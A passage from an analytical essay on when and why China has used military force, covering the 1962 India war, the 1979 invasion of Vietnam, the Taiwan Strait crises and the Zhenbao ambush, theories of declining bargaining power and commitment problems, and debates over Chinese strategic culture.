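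Fravel's theory better explains the timing. He argues that states fight over territory when their hold on it is weakening, and in 1962 China was losing ground in the west while it was also weak at home. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's crash programme of collective farming and industry, had ended in famine. There was unrest in Xinjiang in April and May, and Chiang was preparing to invade. In June, Zhou said the Americans and Chiang were exploiting "our dire straits". Fravel thinks the hunger made Chinese leaders less willing to let any challenge pass, because they saw each one as an outsider taking advantage of them. His account also resolves Whiting's doubt about the tiny posts, since each one could change who held a valley even though they couldn't threaten China.

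Fravel therefore gives the best account of why China fought that autumn, and Garver adds a plausible reason why it attacked with such force. Both rely on Chinese sources written to justify the war. The fullest version of Mao's remarks to his generals comes from a popular history by two former soldiers, which Beijing banned soon after it appeared. Garver considers it credible, but the order of the decisions is more certain than Mao's exact words.

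The attack was partly preemptive, since India had announced that it would clear Chinese troops from the ridge and had already tried once. But China didn't need an offensive along the whole border to hold one ridge, so the attack was mostly preventive, meant to stop India from taking more land in the years ahead.

### Why the risk looked acceptable

China estimated that India's armed forces were about a sixth the size of its own. Indian troops at the front were short of food and winter clothing, while the Chinese had more men, more heavy weapons and better roads. That advantage might have shrunk if China had waited until the following summer.

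Mao told his generals that the United States and the Soviet Union would both oppose the war, but he had reason to think neither would fight. Cabot's assurance had made an American-backed landing from Taiwan unlikely. On October 14 Khrushchev told the Chinese ambassador that the Soviet Union would stand with China. Chinese leaders thought he wanted their support in a coming confrontation over Cuba, where he was secretly installing nuclear missiles. President Kennedy revealed the missiles on October 22, two days after the Chinese attack. Beijing may have known a crisis was coming, but Moscow had expected it no earlier than mid-November, so some of the timing was luck.

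Winter also limited how long China could fight. The Tibet command had warned that after heavy snow fell, it would struggle to move supplies and reinforcements over the passes. China needed to finish quickly, and it was able to because the Indian army in the east had collapsed and could not keep fighting. In Korea, by contrast, Mao had faced a stronger enemy and needed nearly three years to get out.

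## Why did China invade Vietnam in 1979?

China's next large war came sixteen years after the one with India and more than two years after Mao's death. It was against Vietnam, an old ally. Beijing had backed the Vietnamese communists against France and then the United States, and by its own count had given them $20 billion in aid.

### From border clashes to war plans

After North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975, Hanoi moved closer to the Soviet Union, which Beijing now regarded as its main enemy. In 1978 Vietnam began forcing ethnic Chinese out of the north. By Beijing's count, border clashes rose from 752 in 1977 to 1,100 in 1978, and they became deadlier. In late August 1978, more than 200 Vietnamese soldiers occupied a ridge on what China considered its side of the border.

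In *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam*, the historian Xiaoming Zhang (2010) traces the first war plans to these clashes. At a meeting in September, the PLA's General Staff considered wiping out one Vietnamese regiment in an isolated border county. Most officers there wanted a larger attack, partly because intelligence reports suggested that Vietnam would soon invade Cambodia, whose genocidal Khmer Rouge government China supported.

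On November 3 Vietnam signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. Later that month China's General Staff raised its target to one or two Vietnamese divisions, and on December 7 the Central Military Commission decided on a limited war. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of December. On December 31 the Chinese Politburo enlarged the plan again, raising the target to three to five divisions and adding a second thrust through Laos.

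A briefing note for Britain's foreign secretary, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *Refugees from Vietnam in Hong Kong* (FCO, 1979), calls Vietnam's action in Cambodia "the trigger" for the war. The dates only partly support this. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia helps explain why China kept expanding its plan, but Chinese officers had already started planning two months before Vietnam's treaty with the Soviet Union, because of disputes over the border and Vietnam's treatment of ethnic Chinese.

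### Deng takes charge

Deng Xiaoping returned to high office in July 1977, while Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, still led the party. According to Vogel's *Deng Xiaoping and the Transformation of China* (2013), Deng's two overriding concerns from then on were defending China against the Soviet Union and Vietnam and getting foreign help to modernise it. By the end of 1978 he was the dominant leader, and the party had made economic modernisation its first priority.

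Deng gave his colleagues three reasons for war. He said the United States, Japan and Europe were too afraid of war to stand up to Moscow, so China had to take the lead. China also needed security for its economic reforms and could not let the Soviet Union and Vietnam squeeze it from both sides. And the PLA had not fought a war for thirty years, so nobody could be sure it was still good enough. These reasons come from a speech he gave on March 16, 1979, the day the withdrawal ended, so they may be tidier than the ones he gave in December.

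Most of the leadership at first opposed Mao's plan to enter the Korean War in October 1950, but Zhang finds no comparable debate over Vietnam in 1978. Deng used his control of the General Staff to push the invasion plan through the military commission weeks before the Politburo formally agreed. Marshal Ye Jianying reportedly opposed the war, but he was in Shanghai when the Politburo met. Scobell describes a more divided leadership than Zhang does. The archives that could settle the disagreement are closed, and the published biographies of several senior leaders leave out what they did about Vietnam.

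### Keeping the Soviet Union out

The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and 54 divisions along its borders with China and Mongolia. China's General Staff thought Moscow might invade and strike at Beijing, send armed exiles into Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, or start border skirmishes. It judged a large invasion unlikely because two-thirds of the Soviet divisions were short of men and equipment, and reinforcing them would mean taking troops from Europe.

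In an earlier article, *China's 1979 War with Vietnam*, Zhang adds that Chinese planners expected the Soviet army to need at least fourteen days to respond. The December order limited the operation to two weeks and to within 50 kilometres of the border, so that it could be nearly finished before Soviet troops were ready. The Politburo also decided that the army would stop after taking the border cities of Cao Bang and Lang Son, regardless of how the fighting had gone. Chinese aircraft could not enter Vietnamese airspace without the commission's permission. Troops in the north went on alert, and the navy sent ships to the Paracel Islands in case the Soviet fleet appeared.

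Deng also wanted Moscow to wonder what the United States would do. He hurried the talks with Washington, and diplomatic relations began on January 1, 1979, even though the two governments had not settled their dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan. On January 29 he told President Jimmy Carter in the Oval Office that China would give Vietnam a limited lesson, and he asked for "moral support".

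The next morning Carter read Deng a handwritten reply. It appears in the State Department's *January–September 1979*, a list of the diplomatic papers. Carter argued that an invasion would not get Vietnam out of Cambodia, might trap China in a quagmire and would hurt China's image. But nothing in Zhang's account suggests that Carter threatened a penalty. On the same trip the Americans proposed joint listening posts in Xinjiang to monitor the Soviet Union, and Deng went home relaxed. In March Deng told the Central Committee that Washington had criticised the war in public, spoken differently in private and passed on intelligence that none of the 54 Soviet divisions was at full strength, though he had an obvious interest in making American support sound firm.

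Deng was fairly open about the coming invasion. In *An interview with Deng*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, a journalist asks whether China plans to go to war with Vietnam. Deng answers that China will do nothing rash but that its word counts, and the journalist takes this as a yes. Two days before the attack, Deng sent Carter a message promising an operation "restricted and limited in scope" (*Oral Message From Chinese Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping to President Carter*, Deng, 1979).

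Deng had done a good deal to reduce the risk of war with the Soviet Union, a nuclear power, but he accepted that some risk remained. He told Carter that China would hold out if the worst happened.

### The fighting

The attack began on February 17 along about 900 kilometres of border. Zhang counts more than 300,000 Chinese troops in the campaign. History News Network's *What China's Last Major War Tells Us About How it Will Fight the Next One* gives 200,000 crossing within hours and another 400,000 in support. Much of the difference may come from which troops each source counts. Vietnam's premier and its chief of staff were both in Phnom Penh that day. Despite months of Chinese threats, Vietnamese leaders had not believed that a fellow socialist country would attack them. However, one senior Vietnamese diplomat claimed that Hanoi had expected an invasion, but a smaller one.

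The Chinese plan depended on two divisions getting behind Cao Bang within 24 hours. Jungle, mountains and ambushes stopped them, and the Chinese commander in the east, Xu Shiyou, delayed his assault. Three days later he learned that only a few Vietnamese troops were holding the city. His planners had not counted the militia, which had 40,000 to 50,000 people in the Cao Bang area alone and cut China's numerical advantage from eight-to-one to two-to-one. Chinese units got lost using maps based on a 1938 French edition. Some infantrymen had tied themselves to the tops of tanks to keep from falling off, and could not get down when the Vietnamese opened fire.

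Chinese troops took the northern half of Lang Son on March 2, the day they were supposed to stop. Even though the war had strict limits, General Xu kept going for three more days and took the rest of the city because Hanoi would not admit losing it. Beijing endorsed his decision, but on March 5 it announced a withdrawal, which it completed on March 16.

Both governments had reasons to understate their own losses. The last row of this table gives outside estimates from The National Interest's *How The 1979 China-Vietnam War Forever Reshaped Asia* (2020). The other figures come from Zhang.

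| Source of the figure | Chinese losses | Vietnamese losses |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 1979 | 20,000 killed or wounded | 57,000 killed or wounded (date of claim unclear) |
| Later Chinese sources | 6,900 killed, about 15,000 wounded | – |
| Hanoi Radio, March 1979 | 42,000 killed or wounded | – |
| Vietnamese estimates | 25,000 killed, 50,000 wounded | – |
| King Chen, a political scientist, 1987 | 25,000 killed, 37,000 wounded | – |
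| Outside estimates | About 26,000 killed | 30,000 to 35,000 killed |

The later Chinese figure fits what Beijing said in 1979, and an internal record of 10,202 wounded soldiers in one region's hospitals partly supports it. But it is far below the others, and nobody outside China can check it properly. Even by the lowest count, China lost nearly ten times as many men in a month as it had in its war with India.

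### Who taught whom a lesson?

In December 1979, Vietnam's premier, Pham Van Dong, told a visiting Mongolian leader that it was Vietnam that had taught China a lesson, according to Mongolian documents described in ChinaFile's *'We're Very Sexy People'*. Hanoi maintained that its militia and local troops had fought without the regular army. Zhang doubts this, because accounts that Vietnamese veterans and others have posted online describe many regular units in the battles.

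The war failed to force Vietnam out of Cambodia, as Carter had predicted, and Vietnamese troops stayed for another ten years. Chinese leaders probably expected this too. In January they dropped a plan to attack through Laos because Vietnam already held most of Cambodia and they no longer believed an attack from the north would change much there. But Zhang does credit the war with helping the Khmer Rouge survive and keep fighting.

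Deng did better against Moscow. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1979 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), the Soviet Union sent long-range bombers to the region. Soviet advisers also urged Hanoi to fly 30,000 troops home from Cambodia, but the Soviet Union did not attack China. Zhang thinks this showed Vietnam that it could not rely on its ally, but Hanoi went on depending on Moscow until the Soviet collapse in 1991.

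Deng had told Carter that China wanted a tranquil border, but fighting there continued for years after the invasion. Zhang lists at least six major clashes between 1980 and 1987, including one in 1984 in which Chinese troops assaulted Vietnamese positions in the mountains at Vi Xuyen. In an earlier article, he describes the shelling and the threats of a second invasion as part of a policy of "bleeding" Vietnam, which had to guard its northern border while fighting in Cambodia and could not sustain both. But in a later article, he writes that nobody in Beijing seems to have foreseen a decade of fighting. Both accounts could be true if Beijing made use of a conflict it had not planned.

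Zhang concludes that the PLA fought badly but China still achieved its strategic goals. He notes that Chinese leaders judge a war more by its political results than by its battles, and during the 1979 war Deng told Japanese journalists that he did not need military achievements. That standard makes it very hard to call the war a failure. Gerald Segal, a British specialist on China's military, argued in 1985 that Beijing had set itself a task it could not have achieved, because it wanted to punish Vietnam severely while keeping the war small. Segal's argument is more convincing for February and March 1979, while Zhang's is more convincing for the following decade, when the harm to Vietnam built up.

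### Was China trying to stop a shift in power?

Robert Ross, an American political scientist, makes the best case for this in *The Indochina Tangle* (1988). In Zhang's summary, Ross argues that China was responding both to Vietnam's conquests and to its cooperation in a Soviet encirclement of China from the south. On this view, Deng went to war for the same reason Christensen says Mao did in Korea, because China would be in a worse position if it fought later. Deng's own second reason for war supports this view. He thought that if China did nothing, Vietnam would become more aggressive and the Soviet Union might be tempted to move in from the north.

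The war was preventive to that extent. It was not preemptive, because nobody in Beijing seems to have thought that Vietnam was about to invade, even though China called the war a "self-defense counterattack". But a government trying to reverse a shift in power would normally try to break the rising opponent or its alliance, and China's plan would have left Vietnam with most of its army, its Soviet treaty and Cambodia. China was also not simply getting weaker, and its leaders believed that American recognition had just tilted the global balance in their favour.

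Zhang's later article offers a better explanation, that China also fought the war to win over the United States. In May 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told Deng that China's opposition to Moscow was only "rhetorical". Deng later admitted that he had not wanted other countries to think China was soft. Li Shenzhi, who advised him on foreign policy, said Deng saw the attack on a Soviet ally as "a vital move" to prove that Chinese and American interests matched. The attempt seems to have worked. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that when Vice President Walter Mondale visited Beijing later in 1979, he told Deng that the two countries had the same objectives in Indochina. After 1980 Washington sold China air defence radars and military helicopters.

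China took no territory and had told its own party organisations in advance that it would not take an inch. Fravel leaves the war out of his data on territorial disputes. The war is an awkward precedent for a confrontation over AI. Deng started it mainly over alignment and reputation, which are closer to what would be at stake over AI than border territory is. But he attacked Vietnam rather than its stronger ally, the Soviet Union, which he feared, and he had tacit help from the United States. Beijing would have no superpower partner in a confrontation with the United States.

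### Forty-seven years without another

China has not fought a large war since 1979, so every claim about how it behaves in one rests on decisions by Mao or Deng, both of whom had spent years at war before they took power. Later leaders may have been more cautious, or they may just have seen no good reason to go to war, and the record doesn't show which.

Hardly anyone still serving in the PLA has fought in a large war. A lieutenant who was twenty-five in 1979 would now be seventy-two. This inexperience may not restrain Beijing, because the PLA was also inexperienced when it invaded Vietnam. Zhang (2015), in *Deng Xiaoping's Long War*, writes that no officer at or below battalion level had been in combat. One of Deng's generals inspected the troops that January and was so appalled that he asked for a month's delay. Deng granted the delay, but he had already counted the army's lack of practice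 among his reasons to fight.

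## When does Beijing use force, and when does it hold back?

In *Defending China* (1985), Gerald Segal examined nine Chinese uses of force and found no obvious pattern. Johnston points out in *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998) that Segal left out the crises that ended peacefully, so he had nothing to compare the nine with. Fravel avoids this problem by starting from all 23 of China's territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005, most of which never led to fighting.

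### Fighting when the position is getting worse

In Fravel's usage, a state's bargaining power in a territorial dispute depends on how much of the disputed land it holds and how much military force it can project over all of it. The relevant military balance is local, so a large country can be weak on a particular border if its army is busy elsewhere. When one side sends in troops, builds roads or occupies empty ground, the other side's leaders become more pessimistic about ever getting a good settlement, and fighting now starts to look better than waiting. The side whose position is improving can be patient, contrary to the common worry that a rising power will attack because it can.

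A state whose position in a territorial dispute is weakening can seize land, or it can use force only to show that it will defend its claim. It more often does the latter when it is too weak to take the land. Leaders are more likely to fight if the land is valuable, if they hold little of it, or if they face other troubles at home or abroad, as China's leaders did in 1962.

By Fravel's count, China used force in six of the 23 disputes, 16 times in all. He includes only operations that involved at least a battalion or its naval equivalent, or in which China seized land, because he wants decisions that top leaders clearly approved. China offered concessions in 17 disputes, and it took less than 3% of the land it contested by force. The last column of this table is a judgement based on his case histories.

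| Dispute | Uses of force | How well the theory fits |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1950–54, 1954, 1955, 1958, 1995–96 | Well from 1954; the earlier clashes continued the civil war |
| Indian border | 1959–61, 1962, 1967, 1986 | Well for 1962 and 1986; thin evidence for 1967; China was gaining ground in 1959–61 |
| Soviet border | 1969 | Well, though the wider rivalry also mattered |
| Vietnamese border | 1980, 1981, 1984 | Badly |
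| Paracel Islands | 1974 | Well |
| Spratly Islands | 1988, 1994 | Well for 1988; unclear for 1994 |

In its land border disputes, China fought only India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, which were strong enough to challenge its hold on the disputed territory. It made deals with weaker neighbours such as Burma and Nepal. A government that simply took what it could would have attacked the weaker neighbours instead.

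### Shelling Jinmen in 1954 and 1958

China could not conquer Taiwan in 1954, and its position was getting worse. The United States was delivering more fighter aircraft to the island, and officials in Washington and Taipei were openly discussing a defence treaty. Chinese leaders feared that a treaty would make Taiwan's separation from the mainland permanent, especially after that summer's Geneva conference divided Vietnam. On July 7 Mao told the Politburo that China had to "destroy the possibility" of the treaty. The army planned to start shelling Jinmen in early August, but floods delayed the artillery, and the shelling began on September 3. Washington and Taipei signed the treaty in December anyway.

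In March 1957 China learned that the United States planned to base Matador missiles, which could carry nuclear warheads, on Taiwan. Joint American and Taiwanese exercises followed in November. In January 1958 reports suggested that Washington might explicitly promise to defend Jinmen. By then, Zhou's offer of peaceful unification had led nowhere, and Beijing had suspended its regular talks with Washington when the Americans replaced their ambassador with a more junior official.

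Chinese generals submitted a plan for an artillery blockade of Jinmen on April 27, 1958, but the shelling began only on August 23. Mao wanted a crisis that summer to rouse the country for the Great Leap Forward. Fravel accepts that this explains the date, but points out that military preparations had started months earlier. According to General Lei Yingfu, Mao believed that China's restraint since the first Taiwan Strait crisis had made it look "weak and easily bullied".

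Mao ended the crisis when he concluded that Washington might press Chiang Kai-shek to abandon the coastal islands. That would have given China more land but cut the last physical link between Taiwan and the mainland. Chinese gunners kept shelling Jinmen on odd-numbered days, and from 1961 to 1979 their shells carried propaganda leaflets.

Of these cases, the Matador deployment comes closest to a rival introducing a new technology. It was one of several grievances, and Beijing waited seventeen months, then shelled an island rather than the missile bases. The shelling did not drive American nuclear weapons off Taiwan, where they stayed until 1974, according to Defense Priorities, an American think tank.

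Mao was still taking a considerable risk. In *Risk, Decision Making, and Intertemporal Choice*, Downing (2026) studies American decisions in both crises using newly declassified papers from the Eisenhower administration. She argues that domestic politics can push presidents toward risky military options that promise to end a crisis quickly, though the prospect of severe consequences can restrain them.

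### The missile tests of 1995–96

The Taiwan Strait then stayed fairly quiet for almost four decades. China still claimed the island, but American support for Taiwan weakened. After 1963 the United States made no big delivery of fighters to Taiwan for a generation. In 1972 President Richard Nixon promised to withdraw all American forces from Taiwan eventually, and in 1979 Washington recognised Beijing.

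By the early 1990s Beijing's position was slipping again. Taiwan was becoming a democracy, and support there for formal independence rose from 8% in 1989 to 27% in 1994. The United States agreed in 1992 to sell the island 150 F-16 fighters. In April 1995 the American secretary of state assured China that a visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, would not fit Washington's unofficial relationship with the island. President Bill Clinton approved the visa a month later.

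China began large exercises that summer. In March 1996, just before Taiwan's presidential election, its missile tests effectively blockaded the island's two main ports. Fravel includes the episode but calls it borderline because nobody fought. Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, counts it as a full crisis, although many American officials thought it was something less.

The tests did not work very well. Johnston reports that Chinese internal reviews concluded the pressure had won Lee votes and alarmed China's neighbours. Many analysts Johnston met in Beijing and Shanghai in 1996 saw only one benefit, that other countries would take China's next threat more seriously.

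### The ambush on Zhenbao Island

On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, even though China was much weaker than the Soviet Union and risked nuclear war. After border talks stalled in 1964, Moscow doubled its infantry divisions in the Soviet Far East and Mongolia, and from early 1967 Soviet troops patrolled the border aggressively. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 made Beijing worry even more that Moscow would take advantage of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against his own party's establishment.

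This is strong evidence for Fravel's theory, because China attacked as its opponent was growing stronger locally. He accepts that the wider rivalry between the two communist powers was also a factor. The Soviet Union kept adding troops in the 1970s, but China did not stage a second ambush. Soviet patrols had become much less aggressive, and China had moved reserves north.

### What the theory leaves out

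Fravel leaves out the 1979 invasion of Vietnam and the 1965 clashes on the Indian border, when China was supporting Pakistan in its war with India, because Beijing was not mainly pursuing territory in either case. Korea was not a territorial dispute either, so his theory directly covers only one of the three famous wars, the 1962 war with India.

He admits that it does not explain the three assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s, which China launched to keep up pressure on Hanoi and resist Soviet influence. He also cannot say why China occupied Mischief Reef in the Spratlys in late 1994, because there are few sources. The Chinese navy may have wanted a better position there for its own reasons.

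Removing those four cases leaves twelve of the sixteen, which is consistent with his claim to explain "the majority". But China's operations of 1954 and 1955 belong to the same crisis, and the table notes problems with 1950–54 and 1959–61. That leaves about nine separate decisions, which is enough to take the theory seriously but not to calculate reliable odds.

Decline is also easy to find in hindsight. Fravel points to an Indian fence in 1967 and a visa in 1995, but most opponents do something similar in most years. The decline may also be partly imaginary. The Wilson Quarterly's *China's Rap Sheet*, summarising Whiting's study of eight Chinese uses of force, lists an exaggerated perception of threat among their common elements. Predicting Chinese behaviour would require knowing in advance which moves Beijing would find intolerable.

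Fravel rejects four rival explanations. One is that China attacks when an opponent is suddenly weak or distracted. But China used force against the Soviet Union in 1969 while Soviet forces were growing, and it did not become more belligerent over Taiwan when the United States was fighting in Iraq. Another is that strong states take land because they can do so easily, but China's growing navy used no force in the Spratlys in the decade after Mischief Reef.

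He also doubts that China fights over one border to look tough on the others, since it made many concessions in the early 1960s. He finds little support for the idea that Chinese leaders start conflicts to distract people from problems at home. The Great Leap Forward affected the timing in 1958, but China has often compromised abroad when it was in trouble at home.

He suggests that the same logic explains Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and Pakistan's attack on India in 1965. If so, part of China's record needs no specifically Chinese explanation. *Embedding China's Maritime Disputes in Generic IR Research* likewise recommends trying explanations that could apply to any country before looking for ones specific to China.

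### Christensen's windows

Christensen's broader argument can also cover Korea and 1979. *What Will Drive China to War?* summarises him as arguing that the Communist Party fights even much stronger opponents when it sees a window of vulnerability opening around its territory and immediate neighbourhood, or a window of opportunity closing on land it wants to control. Fravel says Christensen's essay influenced him, but he looks at China's position in a particular dispute, whereas Christensen looks at its overall position in the world.

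The wider version is harder to test, because a great power's overall position is always changing and there is usually some trend to worry about. On the Soviet border in the 1970s, for example, Moscow's forces kept growing, which looks like an opening window of vulnerability, but China did not attack again. To explain this, Fravel can point to calmer patrols and Chinese reinforcements on the border. A defender of Christensen could reply that China's new relationship with the United States had improved its overall position.

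FPRI's *China's Closing Window* (2025) applies a similar argument to China today. It warns that Beijing's options are narrowing as its timelines shorten, which could drive it to gamble on a crisis to preserve the regime's legitimacy. But it argues that deterrence, outside pressure and ways to back down could prevent this.

The choice between the two theories matters most when a rival's gain has nothing to do with land. Fravel's evidence comes from territorial disputes, which Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, found were more likely to end in war than disputes over policy or over who should govern. Only Christensen's theory would apply directly to a rival that was pulling ahead in general strength, and it has weaker support.

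### The logic in numbers

Both theories involve a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a deal that would avoid war may fail. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell analysed this problem mathematically. The small model below follows their logic, but it is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from Chinese cases.

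Two states want something worth 1. The declining state would win a war now with probability p and a war later with probability p′, and the winner would keep everything. War does damage worth c to the declining state in either case. Its leaders weight the future by d and the present by 1 − d.

If it attacks now, it can expect p − c. If it waits, suppose that its rival lets it have the whole prize for the time being, which is worth 1 − d. Later the rival only has to offer what the weakened state could get by fighting, which is p′ − c, or nothing if a war would cost more than it was likely to win. The declining state therefore attacks if:

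p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(p′ − c, 0)

Suppose p is 0.5, c is 0.1 and d is 0.9, so attacking is worth 0.4. If the state's chance of winning later drops to 0.1, waiting is worth only 0.1, and the state attacks. If the chance drops only to 0.45, waiting is worth 0.415, and the state waits. The state attacks if its later chance is below about 0.43. A fairly small decline can therefore cause a war even if the rival offers everything it has today, because the rival can't commit to future concessions.

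The result depends heavily on the cost of war, c. If c is 0.45, perhaps because the opponent has nuclear weapons, attacking is worth 0.05 and waiting is worth at least 0.1, so the state waits however weak it expects to become. Leaders who care more about the present also have more reason to wait, since they can enjoy the prize now without fighting for it.

The model assumes that leaders know their chances of winning now and later, and that war would be equally damaging at either time. It also assumes that they have no other way to slow the rival, that no third country joins in, and that one war settles the matter. China's wars with India and Vietnam settled very little. In 1954 and 1958 China had almost no chance of conquering Taiwan, so the model implies it should have done nothing. Instead, it shelled a small island to influence what Washington and Taipei did next, a more limited use of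 force that the model leaves out. The model therefore fits the 1962 war better than the Taiwan crises.

### Compromise, reassurance and weakness

China has settled most of its territorial disputes, usually receiving less than half of the contested land. Fravel argues in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* that Beijing made these deals mainly when it felt insecure at home. It gave up claims against neighbours in return for their help, such as refusing to support rebels, after the revolt in Tibet, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and separatist violence in Xinjiang.

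This seems to conflict with his argument that trouble at home makes Chinese leaders more willing to fight. In 1962, China signed border treaties with North Korea and Mongolia but went to war with India, probably because India was advancing into disputed land and the other two were not. So domestic weakness alone does not indicate whether Beijing will settle a dispute or fight over it.

American reassurance may also have prevented some crises over Taiwan. In July 1999 Lee Teng-hui described relations between Taiwan and China as "special state-to-state", and Beijing reacted angrily. Clinton telephoned the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, to repeat that the United States held to its one-China policy, and he sent envoys to Beijing and Taipei. In August 2002 Lee's successor, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of "one country on each side" of the strait, and Washington said publicly that it did not support independence.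 China used no force either time. Fravel partly credits the American statements, and the party's newspaper mentioned them in 2002. But this doesn't prove that China would otherwise have acted, and the Cabot assurance of 1962 is better documented.

In 1986 China occupied an Indian observation post at Sumdurong Chu, near the ridge where the 1962 war had begun. Each side moved several divisions into the area, but this confrontation ended in talks. Fravel notes that India was advancing only in a small area, that China could match India's troops there, and that China was much more stable than in 1962.

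Sometimes Beijing held back only because it was weak. In 1959 South Vietnam arrested Chinese fishermen in the Paracels and evicted them from several islands, and China did not have the navy to respond. By the early 1970s its navy had improved, and the prospect of oil had made the islands more valuable. South Vietnam and the Philippines were also occupying reefs and islands in the nearby Spratlys. In January 1974 South Vietnamese sailors again removed Chinese fishermen from the Paracels. China sent ships, won a two-day battle and took the rest of the archipelago. The ships had to come from distant bases, so Beijing probably had not planned the battle.

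Other scholars put more weight on what China would lose through aggression. Idomoto (2025) argues that free trade and the norm against taking territory have made those losses too great for conquest to be a likely way for China to gain influence. He also thinks that China's neighbours are stronger, and better protected by geography, than people often assume. Ketian Zhang (2019) finds that China refrained from coercion in the South China Sea between 2000 and 2006, after using military coercion there in the 1990s. Idomoto's arguments could help explain this restraint. Fravel attributes it to China having improved its own position by then and signed agreements with the other claimants.

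China has been most careful with the United States. Godwin and Miller report that Chinese and American scholars agree Beijing has consistently tried to avoid fighting American forces in crises since the Korean War, even while threatening or using force against others. They caution that this pattern might not hold in a future crisis over Taiwan.

### How far China escalates

Johnston's data help show how much force China uses once a dispute turns military. He drew on a collection of more than 2,000 "militarized interstate disputes" since 1816. Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) describe the collection and define these disputes as cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force short of war against another.

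Until 1990, China was involved in more military disputes than any other major power except the United States. Johnston warns that this does not make China the second most aggressive, because the count includes disputes that other countries started. He also scored how hostile each state's actions were, from no military response up to war. China's average was higher than normal, by a margin that would occur by chance only about once in eighty tries, while the American average was lower than normal. So China seems to use a good deal of force once a dispute has become military, though part of the gap may come from what it was fighting over, such as Taiwan and its own borders.

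These figures are less reliable than they look. Johnston assumed that any errors in the dataset were random and would cancel out. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Dataset, 1816-2014*, later checked the original records and reported "an overwhelming number of errors". *China's Conflict Behaviour. Domestic and International Drivers*, a newer statistical study of the years 1949 to 2014, finds that international conditions, including gaps in power, strongly affect China's behaviour in disputes. Johnston's data end in 1992 and include only three Chinese disputes from the 1990s, which he warned against treating as a trend.

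## Does Chinese strategic culture predict anything?

Fravel's theory could apply to any country with a disputed border. Writers on strategic culture think that China's behaviour also depends on its leaders' shared beliefs about war. Jack Snyder, an American political scientist, introduced the concept in the 1970s to help explain an adversary's nuclear doctrine (Scobell 2005, *Strategic Culture and China*). Scholars have since used it to argue that China is unusually peaceful, unusually ready to fight, or both.

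### A peaceful civilisation?

*China and Strategic Culture* (Scobell 2002) collects statements by Chinese officials describing their country's tradition as uniquely peaceful. The government's 1998 defence white paper traced its defensive policy to 5,000 years of peace-loving history. General Li Jijun, a former deputy head of China's Academy of Military Sciences, called the Chinese "a defensive-minded people" and cited the Great Wall. Other writers cite Zheng He, a Ming dynasty admiral who sailed to East Africa without founding colonies. One military scholar says that nearly all of the 3,700 to 4,000 wars in China's dynastic history were civil wars or wars to unify the country. But calling a war unification assumes that the losers already belonged to China, and they may have fought because they rejected that claim.

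Many Western scholars used to hold a similar view. They pointed to Confucius and his follower Mencius, who taught that a ruler becomes secure by governing virtuously and should use force only as a last resort. In a chapter for Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996), Alastair Iain Johnston explained that, on this view, China should become less coercive as it grows stronger, because it will be better able to win over rivals with wealth and recognition. Most theories of power politics predict the opposite.

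Huiyun Feng argued for the defensive view in *Chinese Strategic Culture and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2007). She studied the beliefs of six communist leaders using operational code analysis, which scores a leader's statements for how hostile he thinks the world is and which methods he prefers. She concluded that their outlook was broadly defensive. Her method has an advantage over reading ancient books because it examines the decision-makers themselves. But it relies on what they said, and a leader who had decided to attack would probably have called the attack defensive too.

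### How Johnston tested the classics

In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Johnston asked whether China had a consistent strategic culture and, if so, whether it affected policy. He began with the Seven Military Classics, which include Sunzi's *Art of War*. American Diplomacy's *Chinese Warfare* (2001) dates six of them to the Warring States period, which ended in 221 BC, and one to the Tang dynasty, centuries later. The Song dynasty compiled them in 1083 and examined its officers on them.

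Earlier writers had used "strategic culture" to cover both what a country thought and what it did, so no behaviour could count against their theories. Johnston's definition covers only beliefs. He looked in each book for answers to three questions:

- Is war a normal part of human affairs?
- Must one side lose for the other to gain?
- Does force work?

The answers should lead to a ranking of three strategies: attacking, defending fixed positions and accommodating the enemy. If the books ranked these differently, Johnston would have to conclude that China had no single strategic culture.

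Johnston used cognitive mapping to find the rankings. He listed each claim that an action leads to a result, then followed the chains of cause and effect to see which actions were supposed to defeat the enemy. He later applied the technique to Mao's writings, including a 1936 essay that recommends retreat. In the essay's argument, retreat leads to victory only by tiring the enemy or luring it into mistakes, so that a counter-attack can succeed. Johnston therefore treats the retreat as a stage in an attack.

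Johnston found two sets of preferences in the ancient texts. The Confucian set ranks accommodation first and attack last. With one exception, the books contain little about how to apply it, and several place it in a golden age of legendary kings. Virtue rarely defeats the enemy in these texts. The other set rests on the belief that enemies are dangerous and that only force finally removes them, so it ranks attack first and accommodation last. Johnston called it "parabellum", after the Latin saying that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. Its central rule is *quan bian*, or absolute flexibility, which means that a strong state should attack, while a weak one should defend itself or make peace until the balance shifts.

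Johnston then turned to the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), which faced Mongol raids from the north. He read the memorials in which officials debated how to respond, and compared Ming policy with the military balance. The Ming tended to act more aggressively when they had a clear advantage and less so when they lost it. Officials who recommended fixed defences or peace treaties tended to present them as temporary measures. The Ming therefore seem to have preferred attacking when they could, even though they are best known for building walls.

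The historian Joseph Esherick (1997), in a review of *Cultural Realism*, found two problems with this test. Johnston counted attacks on Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory as offensive uses of force, so a government that only chased out raiders would look aggressive. Johnston also tended to read any advice to hold back as a sign of military weakness, but Chinese rulers may have kept their armies weak because they did not value war highly. If so, the weakness he treats as an outside constraint was partly a product of the peaceful culture he dismisses. This objection is hard to answer from the memorials alone.

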